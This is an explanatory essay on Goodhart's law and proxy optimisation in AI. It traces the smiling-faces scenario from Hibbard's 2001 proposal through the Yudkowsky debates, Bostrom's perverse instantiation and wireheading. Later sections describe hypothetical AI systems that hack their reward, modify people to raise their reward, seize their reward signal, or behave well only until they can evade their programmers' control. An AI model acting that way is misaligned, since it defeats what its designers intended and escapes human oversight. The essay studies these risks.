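# Optimising a proxy for human values: Goodhart's law, outer misalignment and the smiling-faces scenario

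## True goals, proxies and optimisers

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems can rarely measure what they want from them, such as whether an answer was honest or whether a person is living well. So they choose something measurable that usually goes along with it, such as a user's rating or a count of smiling faces, and build the system to increase that. Researchers in AI safety worry that a capable enough system would increase this measure in ways that destroy what the designers wanted. The usual illustration is a machine that fills the world with smiling faces but leaves nobody happy, which goes back to a 2001 proposal to reward machines for human smiles.

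The *true goal* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. A *proxy* is something measurable that the designers build or train the system to increase in place of the true goal. An *optimiser* is any process that searches among options for one that scores highly. It can be a computer program or a company trying to raise a sales figure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives these terms a simple mathematical form. Let S be the set of states the world could be in. The true goal assigns each state s a number G(s), and the proxy assigns it a number M(s). The person in charge does not know enough to choose by G, so they set a threshold c and allow only states where M(s) is at least c.

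*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely a process searches for outcomes that score highly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, raising c makes the search harder, because fewer states qualify and the ones that do are more unusual. Enlarging S makes the search wider, because it adds states that nobody considered when picking the proxy.

In *reinforcement learning*, a method of training by trial and error, the proxy is a *reward*, a number the system receives after it acts. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the system chooses its actions or outputs. In each round of training, the policy tries something, a scoring process returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rewarded choices more likely. Suppose a policy picks between two answers with equal probability, and the first earns 1 while the second earns 0. Each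 adjustment makes the first answer more likely, and after enough rounds the policy gives it almost every time, regardless of why it earned the 1.

Developers of language models often collect human judgements of sample answers, train a second network to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this second network, called a *reward model*, as only a proxy for human preference. The text also cautions against thinking of the procedure as ordinary supervised training with a different formula. The policy learns from answers it generates itself, so as it changes, the reward model has to score answers less and less like the ones people judged.

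### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can fail because someone is trying to move it, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities gave up direct ceilings on bank lending and set out to steer credit through interest rates and market operations. Their official index was M3, a broad total of the money in the economy that includes most bank deposits. Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England at the time, recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014) that M3 then rose far faster than past statistics implied, at an annualised rate of almost 30% in one half-year of 1973.

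M3 rose partly because companies could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. Banks competing for business had raised the interest they paid on deposits and held down the interest they charged on loans, and at times the deposit rate was higher. Borrowing to deposit raised M3 without anyone making or buying anything, and Goodhart judged much of the increase "artificial". The Bank encouraged more of it through one of its own instruments of control, a call for banks to lodge special deposits with it, which narrowed the gap between the two rates further. Meanwhile M1, a narrower total that Goodhart had urged his colleagues to watch instead, stayed close to the predictions of earlier research.

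In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Old relationships had many other reasons to fail in the 1970s, including an oil shock and a property crash, but Goodhart was struck that in most countries the worst failures came in whichever monetary total the central bank had chosen as its target.

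A relationship can collapse even if it was real. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. M3, for example, had moved with incomes under the old banking rules.

Most people know the law in a different wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence about examination performance in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of auditing in British universities. She was following Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

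McIntyre (2000) describes Strathern's version as more succinct and more general than the original. It is both, but it leaves out the amount of pressure. Goodhart says that pressure, which can vary in degree, tends to break a relationship between two quantities, whereas Strathern says that a single measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Read literally, Strathern's version is too strong, because a thermostat has a temperature reading as its target and the reading remains a good measure of the temperature. Goodhart's "tend to" leaves room for such cases. His wording is also more useful for AI, because the practical question is usually how much optimisation a given proxy can withstand. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly argue that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

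Neither wording implies that the true goal suffers, because a measure can become uninformative while the thing it measured stays the same. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the true goal. The worry about smiling faces concerns the strong form.

Goodhart later applied the idea to machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies prediction models that developers train on clean data, after which the people subject to the predictions pay to alter their own inputs. People do the gaming here, as the companies did in 1973. But an optimiser working alone on a fixed proxy can also cause a collapse. Only one of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish involves a second party with interests of its own.

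### The printed faces

Suppose the true goal is hours of good human life and the proxy is the reading on a smile counter. One unit of resources can produce either an hour of good life, during which the counter records 10 smiles, or 1,000 printed pictures of smiling faces, which the counter also counts. The system has 100 units, and its objective is to maximise the reading.

A weak system with no printer can only spend its units on people or leave them idle. Ten units spent on people produce a reading of 100 and all hundred produce 1,000, so it spends everything on people. To an observer, this system looks *aligned*, meaning that it appears to pursue what its designers want. For every option it has, the reading is exactly ten times the number of good hours, so the two are perfectly correlated.

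If the system is then given a printer, each unit it moves from people to printing loses 10 smiles and gains 1,000, a net rise of 990.

| Units spent on printing | Counter reading | Hours of good life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,990 | 99 |
| 10 | 10,900 | 90 |
| 50 | 50,500 | 50 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0 |

A system that maximises the reading ends up in the bottom row, with a hundred times the original score and no good life. The correlation across these options is still perfect, but it is now negative, and each extra hour of good life goes with a reading 990 lower.

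The objective was the same in both cases, but the available options differed. An observer could have learned from the weak system's good record that it had no easier way to raise the count, but very little about whether raising the count was a sensible objective.

The danger is easy to see when a printer makes 1,000 faces per unit, but harder to see if engineers improve the printer slowly. At 9 faces per unit, spending on people still adds more to the count, so the system spends all 100 units on them. At 11, it spends nothing on them. The counter reading rises from 1,000 to 1,100, a 10% increase that would look like ordinary progress on a chart, while the hours of good life fall from 100 to zero. Tests at 5, 7 and 9 faces per unit would not have revealed this. The change is so sudden partly because the example assumes linear returns. If each additional picture counted for slightly less than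 the last, the system would shift its spending gradually.

The example relies on assuming that the counter cannot tell a printed face from a real one, that printing is cheap, and that nobody switches the machine off at the third row of the table. It shows that a system with a record of good behaviour can have a disastrous objective, but it does not show how often this is true of real systems.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves similar results in a general model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward will bring about a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy with an astronomical number of bits. A companion result, called "Goldilocks' Law", concerns agents with limited capabilities. If the designers constrain the agent's capabilities tightly enough, some proxy will improve on the present state of affairs, as the smile counter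 did before the printer arrived, however few bits about the true reward they supply.

A trained system can begin to exploit a proxy without being given a new option such as the printer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of language models and related models, defines a reward as misspecified when it doesn't preserve the true objective's order of preference. By that definition the smile counter was misspecified from the start, although none of the weak system's options exposed the fault. The survey describes a similar course of events in training. Early on, a high reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. The policy could in principle have produced any string of text from the start, but the search had not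 yet reached the bad ones.

### Outer and inner misalignment, and two senses of "drift"

The smile counter is a case of *outer misalignment*, in which designers give a system the wrong objective, so pursuing it faithfully leads to bad results. In *inner misalignment*, the trained system pursues something other than the objective its designers trained it on. For example, if every smile in the training data occurred in a brightly lit room, the system might learn to pursue bright rooms. That would be inner misalignment even if smiles were the right thing to count.

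*Take Goodhart Seriously* describes both gaps: the trained system does not fully satisfy its training objective, and that objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. Both gaps can occur in the same system. A bad outcome alone does not show which one caused it, because a world full of printed faces and a world full of empty bright rooms are equally far from what anyone wanted.

The word "drift" has two senses, which makes it easy to confuse the two failures. *Goodhart-style drift* is the widening gap between proxy and true goal as optimisation pressure grows while the proxy stays the same. The table of printed faces shows this gap widening from top to bottom. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which uses the phrase "proxy drift" in passing, treats the gap as a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. Two systems with the same evaluator can therefore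 end up at different distances from the true goal if one searches more aggressively.

*Learned-objective drift* is a change, during training, in what the system pursues. A smile-counting system might begin by working for smiles and, after some months of further training, work for the approval of the engineer who reads the counter. This could happen with no printer available and no increase in optimisation pressure. In Goodhart-style drift, the system's objective is to raise the count at every stage.

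## 2001–2012: Rewarding a machine for human smiles

The smiling-faces scenario grew out of a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, he suggested rewarding machines for human happiness rather than for smiles themselves. Smiles were one of several signs a machine would use to recognise happiness.

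Hibbard wanted an alternative to rules such as the three laws that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's fiction, the first of which forbids harming a human being. He objected that laws are always ambiguous, and he did not want a "super-intelligent lawyer" searching them for loopholes. He thought it safer to control what a machine learns to value. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and these predictions would count as rewards. Hibbard ruled out any values that served a machine's own interests.

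Hibbard warned that maximising average human happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 9, 8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, their average is 6. If the unhappy one dies, the average rises to 8.5, although nobody has become happier. Hibbard instead took as his model a mother's love for her children, in which she values each child and puts her effort where it is needed, but he gave no formula for it. His warning has the same form as the objection he would spend the next decade resisting, that a powerful machine might raise a measure of human welfare by destroying the welfare itself.

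### The mannequins

Hibbard's main critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They argued on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superintelligent machines. In an email of 12 December 2002, Hibbard held that a machine which learns from reward must also model the world to work out which of its actions led to which rewards, and that planning would emerge from that model. Yudkowsky replied the same day. He granted that the machine would have a world model and asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted.

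Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could correct the mistake afterwards. A machine able to rewrite itself would evaluate each possible change by its current goals. The reward system that its designers meant to keep teaching it with might later alter those goals, so the machine would remove that system.

The argument resumed in May 2003, in a thread called *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI was the institute). Hibbard worried mostly about power. He expected companies to build machines that valued profit and governments to build machines that valued political and military power, unless a public movement forced regulation on them. In an email of 10 May, Yudkowsky saw the danger as somebody "getting the definitions *wrong*" and building a machine that did something they had not expected. Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation that would help.

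On 29 May 2003 Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed at 10^15 operations per second, must have "human happiness" as its only initial reward. Experts on human behaviour would train an algorithm to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. About an hour and a half later, Yudkowsky (2003) objected that a drug would satisfy this definition, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard quoted the objection in his email of 30 May. The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight.

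Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, not an intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, uses a model of the world to foresee the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model links happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with hunger, loneliness and drug addiction. A baby starts out with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles that grow into a rich set of values about its mother. Hibbard gave himself as another example, saying that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but that nothing in his model of the world suggested drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

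The example does show that a mind can start with crude signals and end up caring about the person who produces them, but not that every intelligent mind would. Yudkowsky had argued in 2002 that human altruism evolved under highly specific selection pressures, in a species whose members argue about one another's motives, and that designers would have to transfer this complexity deliberately. A rich model of the world is also useful for finding easy ways to raise a reward. If the reward is a recogniser's output, a machine that understands families and friendship knows one way to raise it, and may know several others if it also understands the recogniser.

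Hibbard also complained that the same argument would defeat any definition of human values in terms of things a machine can observe. This is roughly true, and Yudkowsky had admitted earlier that month that his own theory was incomplete and that he could not yet write out the full specification.

### The 2004 revision and the molecular smileys

Hibbard's next version, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), dropped the hard-wired recogniser. He reasoned that a fixed one would be unsafe in a world that intelligent machines were changing, so he divided the learning between two sets of processes. The first set would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to act, rewarded only by human happiness as the first set defined it at the time. Some proposals from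 2025 resemble this design.

The paper also dealt with the averaging problem by having the machine go on counting people after their deaths, at the lowest possible value. In the example of the three people, the death of the unhappy one would then lower the average from 6 to about 5.7. The machine would weight long-term happiness heavily, so that it would not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure, and would weight unhappiness more than happiness.

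In mid-2006 Yudkowsky circulated the draft of a book chapter, which Oxford University Press published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In the draft, he quoted the 2001 column as an example of a technical failure and asked whether a superintelligence with the recogniser it described wired into it would end up tiling the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

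In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the primitive neural networks the chapter went on to discuss, and that Yudkowsky should criticise the 2004 version. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would not mistake a smiley for a face. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a page on his own website, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, arguing that the scenario needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

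In his email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that the machine's mistake would look foolish only when compared with what its programmers intended. The machine does not review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." Yudkowsky and others later made this a general reply to the claim that a superintelligence would know what people meant. He also saw no relevant difference between the 2004 paper's design and the earlier one. He had quoted the column because it was a journal publication with a clear introductory paragraph, and he offered to mention the newer design in a footnote.

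The next day Hibbard repudiated hard-wired recognition and set out six conditions that a fair test of his ideas would have to grant:

- The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how.
- It counts the dead as maximally unhappy.
- It does not gain simply from an increase or decrease in the number of people.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
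- It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It models how people affect one another's happiness.

Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and did not work through it. That was a pity, because the list is much harder to criticise than the paragraph from 2001. Hibbard no longer endorsed that paragraph as a design, and wrote a week later that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it.

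### Telling a smiley from a smile

In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky answered the charge of contradiction with an argument he developed further in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008). He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. A program can easily tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels. To classify them, however, it has to label each one "smile" or "not a smile", and nothing in the picture itself settles which label its designer had in mind.

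In the essay, the machine learns from eleven labelled examples and later receives eleven new, unlabelled ones. Many rules fit the labels, and the table compares two of them: "a smile on a living face" and "anything shaped like a smile".

| Examples | Label in training | "A smile on a living face" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| 4 frowns | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
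| 2 cats, a boat and a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| 1 new human smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| 2 new frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies and 2 nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| 2 molecular smileys | None | Not a smile | Smile |

Both rules get every training label right, so the designer cannot tell from the machine's score which one it has learned. They differ only on the molecular smileys. The designer knows immediately that smileys do not count, but knows this from what the machine is meant to do. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting artworks might find it obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

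Labelled examples alone do not determine how to classify new pictures, as a small case shows. There are 16 possible black-and-white pictures with four pixels, and 65,536 ways to divide them into two classes. After someone labels 11 of the pictures, 32 of those ways still fit the labels. For each of the five unlabelled pictures, half of these put it in one class and half in the other. Yudkowsky's own example uses pictures 256 pixels on each side. There are 2^65,536 such pictures, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two classes.

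In practice, learning programs often classify new pictures well, because each program favours some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this preference *inductive bias*. So the two-dataset argument shows only that the labels don't determine whether a superintelligence would accept smileys, and that the answer depends on how the machine learns.

Hibbard was right that even simple networks can learn to separate smileys from faces. Adding a few smileys to the training set with the label "not a smile" would exclude the rule "anything shaped like a smile", but not rules that go wrong only on objects nobody thought to include. For example, the negative examples in Yudkowsky's 2006 email were dogs, cats, boats and a car, so the rule "any human face" would also have fitted the labels. The frowns he used in 2008 exclude that rule.

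Some unforeseen cases also raise moral questions that the people who labelled the data never had to consider. Yudkowsky's example is the dispute over whether to withdraw life support from Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn whether withdrawing life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on it.

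Hibbard gave his best answer in an email of 15 June 2006. He argued that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand each other's words. If a machine is rewarded for agreeing with people when it learns classifications, it will learn to classify as they do, and people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He conceded that people disagree about some cases, but his answer to the smiley objection did not depend on them. This also answers the two-dataset argument, because continuing agreement from people could supply information that a fixed set of labels leaves out, but only if the machine can tell real agreement from an imitation.

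### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies all of another 100 held-back photographs. The Pentagon finds in its own tests that the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

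This story is a parable, not a documented case, so it is not evidence of how often networks fail in this way. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of its history, concludes that it probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version that already calls it a "legend".

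In the tank story, the held-back photographs came from the same batch as the training photographs, so they had the same flaw and could not expose it. A larger network would not have helped. Yudkowsky adds that if the researchers had wanted a weather detector, they could have used the same photographs and labels, and would have called the network stupid if it had learned to find tanks instead.

### Printed faces, wired faces and manufactured agreement

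The correspondence and the essay describe three different failures. A better recogniser would fix only the one in which the machine mistakes smileys for faces.

In the case of the mannequins and the molecular smileys, the recogniser accepts imitations, and the machine fills the world with them because they are easier to produce than happy people. Researchers later disagreed about whether to call this outer or inner misalignment. Hibbard's point about accuracy applies fully here, since a recogniser that rejected every imitation the machine could make would solve the problem.

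Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard has succeeded, and that the machine's concept covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. He argues that a powerful machine would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The machine would be classifying these faces correctly, since they are human and smiling. But smiling would no longer indicate happiness, and recognising smiles more accurately would not change that.

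Hibbard could fairly object that his proposal never relied on faces alone, and that a person with a wired face would not sound or move like a happy one. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, had already put a harder version of the problem to him in June 2006. Powell wrote that a machine that met all six of Hibbard's conditions could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the reward should be "long-term life satisfaction", not immediate pleasure, and Powell answered that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead. In an email of 8 June, Hibbard responded that people recognise long-term satisfaction in others who are active, loved, curious and busy with meaningful work, but not in someone whose pleasure centres are permanently on, and that the machine would judge the same way.

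Powell also said he would never switch on people's pleasure centres because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would pursue only what made them happy. Hibbard thought the difference was small, since what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. But a machine that treats people's words as evidence of their satisfaction has no particular reason to obey them, and it may try to change what they say instead.

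The 2004 design defines happiness by agreement, so a machine can do well by manufacturing agreement. In 2006 Yudkowsky imagined molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!". In 2008 he imagined the machine mass-producing things that, by its own standards, resembled programmers who call hydrogen atoms happy. Hydrogen atoms are easy to make, so the machine could then produce "happiness" in enormous quantities.

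He left out a step, because in Hibbard's design the processes that act are rewarded only for happiness, and agreement rewards only the processes that learn to recognise it. The acting processes would have a reason to manufacture agreement only if they foresaw that it would loosen the definition of happiness and so make their future rewards easier to earn. A machine that plans far ahead, as Hibbard wanted his to do, might well foresee this. The design is also circular, which makes the fault hard to repair. The machine counts agreement only from those it currently recognises as people, so if it ever mistook a speaker for a person, the speaker's approval would help to confirm the mistake.

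All three machines would behave well while they were weak. A young machine cannot build molecular smileys, so programmers never get the chance to correct it for building them. By the time it can, Yudkowsky wrote, a vast number of smileys outweighs the programmers' frowns. A weak machine with a perfect smile recogniser can get smiles only by pleasing people. A machine rewarded for agreement has to earn it from people as long as nothing else within its reach can say yes.

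The machine could behave well without hiding anything, but Yudkowsky's 2003 email also mentioned a machine that behaves well because it calculates that it would lose a fight. A reader who commented on *Magical Categories* thought this reason was more important. If the machine values every smile equally, it could get far fewer smiles by pleasing its programmers than it could make later. In the example of the printed faces, people provide at most 1,000 smiles and the printer provides 100,000. A machine that understood this would behave well mainly so that its programmers would let it reach the printer. This explanation assumes much more than the one in which the machine simply lacks a printer, because the machine must foresee its future powers and understand that its programmers might stop it.

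### The 2012 note

In September 2012 Hibbard published a one-page note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. By then he had restated the proposal as a social contract requiring any mind much more intelligent than humans to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He wrote that his error was to overlook that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this a specific example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described in 2005 and 2011 respectively. He still rejected the claim that his machine would tile the galaxy with smiling faces, but considered that argument moot now that he had admitted the true error.

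Hibbard's concession is in one way more damaging than the smiley objection. The modified people are real, and their satisfaction may be real too, so the recogniser has nothing to reject. His appeal to human consensus does not help, because the machine could modify people until they approved of the result. Hibbard's note mentions neither Powell's satisfaction centres nor Yudkowsky's wired faces, but he accepts their shared point that altering a person can be easier than improving that person's life.

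It also helps explain why Hibbard called the smiley argument moot. Nobody should build a machine that would remake people to suit its reward, whether or not a smiley could also fool it. Better recognition might keep a machine from accepting smileys, but it would not stop the machine from changing the people it recognises. Hibbard withdrew the old design instead of trying to repair it, in favour of a new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*.

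## 2007–2014: From one example to a general argument

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about one design, so a reader could accept every objection and conclude only that smiles make a bad reward. Between 2007 and 2014, Yudkowsky and others defended the much broader claim that almost any goal short enough to write down would lead to disaster if a powerful enough optimiser pursued it.

The worry was much older. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. A stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a learning machine in charge of launching weapons. Its makers would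 have to train it on a war game, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the expense of national survival.

Wiener concluded that people had better be sure they give such a machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This advice applies when the machine, once started, acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in effectively. By contrast, a factory owner who inspects the warehouse every Friday can misstate the goal and lose only a week's bottles.

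Wiener said less about why a stated purpose would so often be only an imitation of the real one. One of his examples is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He attributed such results to incomplete communication between two parties foreign to each other. This explanation leaves open whether more careful communication would solve the problem.

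### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) argued that it would not. Its example is an imaginary device called an outcome pump, which contains a tiny time machine but no mind. The user sets the probability that each outcome will trigger a reset of time. An outcome's final probability is proportional to its ordinary probability times its chance of not triggering a reset. If heads has a 99% chance of triggering a reset and tails has a 1% chance, a fair coin comes up tails 99% of the time.

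In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user selects her body from a photograph and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her out to 20 metres, and the gas main has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and throwing her 60 metres. If the 60-metre outcome is 10 times as likely to escape a reset as the 20-metre one, the rescue is still 100 times as likely as the explosion. If it is 10,000 times as likely to escape, the explosion becomes 10 times as likely as the rescue. Both settings favour greater distance, but the second applies far more optimisation pressure.

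The pump also has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to reset. Pressing the button is another proxy, this time for the user's regret, so it is not the general safeguard it appears to be. A burning beam falls and kills the user before they can reach the button, so the pump has prevented the press but not an outcome the user would regret.

The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook such outcomes because they never consider plans they would reject at once. He gives the example of biologists who expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When researchers tried this in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism.

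His other premise is that what people want from a rescue depends on a great many things, and nobody can tell beforehand which will matter. The user wants the mother alive, uninjured and not traumatised, would accept the death of the family dog, and might hesitate over the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky says a complete description of these judgements would be finite but not small. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

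This conclusion is too strong for weak optimisers, and Yudkowsky allows for genies that lack the power or intelligence to be dangerous. His pump breaks down if the user asks for something too improbable. A pump that broke down at anything less likely than 1 in 1,000 could deliver the firefighter in the invented example but not the explosion. A short wish can be safe when every outcome within reach is fairly ordinary. The argument applies to optimisers that can reach very unusual outcomes, which the wisher has never had reason to think about.

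In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as a claim that a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. He said the essay was about how much information designers would have to build into what a machine wants, regardless of what it could predict or understand. The essay's example supports his reading, because the pump doesn't understand anything.

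### Fragile value

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that some human values behave more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. If one factor is zero, the whole product is zero. If a good future were instead the sum of ten equal goods, a machine that omitted one of them could still deliver 90% of the value, so designers would not have to get the goal exactly right even if it was complicated.

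Yudkowsky describes three minds that each have almost all human values but lack one. The first lacks boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. The second has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible.

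The argument also depends on the premise that intelligent minds do not all eventually develop human values such as boredom. Yudkowsky argues that human boredom, which leads people to seek novelty for its own sake, is a particular product of evolution. Most optimisers would explore only as far as doing so served their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. Nor would a machine that lacked a human value notice and add it, because the addition would serve none of its existing goals. Yudkowsky concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

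*Value is Fragile* states this conclusion without the full argument, which Yudkowsky says relies on about three-quarters of his earlier posts. The three cases are persuasive about what would happen if a value disappeared entirely from a mind that controlled everything, but much less so about a value that a machine had slightly wrong, or a future that several different minds shared. Yudkowsky's companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, sounds less demanding. It puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of values whose loss would be worst, and suggests that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just the few things on that list. If so, a mind could differ from human minds in most details and still produce something worthwhile.

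### Perverse instantiation

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a wider academic audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a review of the book, Brundage noted that earlier work on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. Bostrom gave the name *perverse instantiation* to cases in which an AI satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. His first series of examples again involves smiles.

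In *Superintelligence*, programmers first give an AI the goal "Make us smile", and it paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. A summary of the book published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, suggests that the programmers had probably imagined an AI that told good jokes.

Next the programmers ask the AI to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles. This rules out the paralysis, but the goal is still a facial expression, which the AI can produce by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles. They could forbid that too, but they could still overlook another method, just as the pump's owner forbade the explosion but did not think of the window.

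"Make us happy" is a better revision because it names what a smile was meant to indicate, so a frozen smile no longer counts. Bostrom's AI now implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains, much as Powell had suggested to Hibbard in 2006. These people may feel intense pleasure, so the AI may have met the goal as worded. The goal does not specify whether pleasure counts as happiness, or whether people must consent to the operation.

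To settle such questions, a programmer would need what Bostrom calls a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how good it is. Bostrom uses happiness only as an example and says that similar problems would arise with justice, freedom or democracy.

Forbidding the AI from doing anything unexpected would not solve the problem. Wolf-Brenner points out in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* that people want AI partly because it can find solutions they had not foreseen. The programmers would still need a way to tell a surprising cure from a surprising paralysis, which again requires them to say what they want.

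Bostrom's examples are meant to end in catastrophe, which takes more than a badly worded goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the chapter, lists two features of these failures: people get no second try, and they have already built an extremely capable agent. The first is close to Wiener's condition. If the programmers could switch the AI off after the first frozen face, they would learn about the mistake with little harm done.

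### Wireheading

Bostrom's electrodes resemble those that the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted in rats' brains in the 1950s. Scientific American's *A Sex Chip?* describes a rat that had not eaten for a day. It set off towards food, received a pleasurable shock on the way and never reached the meal. Reason (2017) notes that this work inspired the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, whose characters use brain implants to stimulate their own pleasure centres. The practice became known as "wireheading".

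In AI safety, *wireheading* means that a system takes control of its reward signal instead of bringing about what its designers intended the signal to measure. Suppose a camera counts smiles and stores the total in a memory cell, and a machine is rewarded according to that total. The machine wireheads if it writes an enormous number into the memory cell without making anyone smile. If it instead freezes people's faces into smiles, it has perversely instantiated the goal of making them smile, because the camera is still counting real smiles.

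A machine's objective determines which of these it would choose. A false total doesn't help a machine whose objective is smiles, but if the objective is a high total, smiles help only until the machine finds an easier way to raise the number. In Bostrom's example, the people are wireheads in Niven's sense but the AI is not, because it changes their brains and leaves its own signal alone.

The two failures overlap when people are the source of the reward. Dewey, whom Hibbard credited alongside Hutter, argued that the goal of reinforcement learning agents is to maximise expected reward, whatever else their designers hoped to teach them. Such an agent has a reason to take control of anything that determines its reward. If Hibbard's machine made people easier to satisfy, it would both satisfy them perversely and seize control of its reward.

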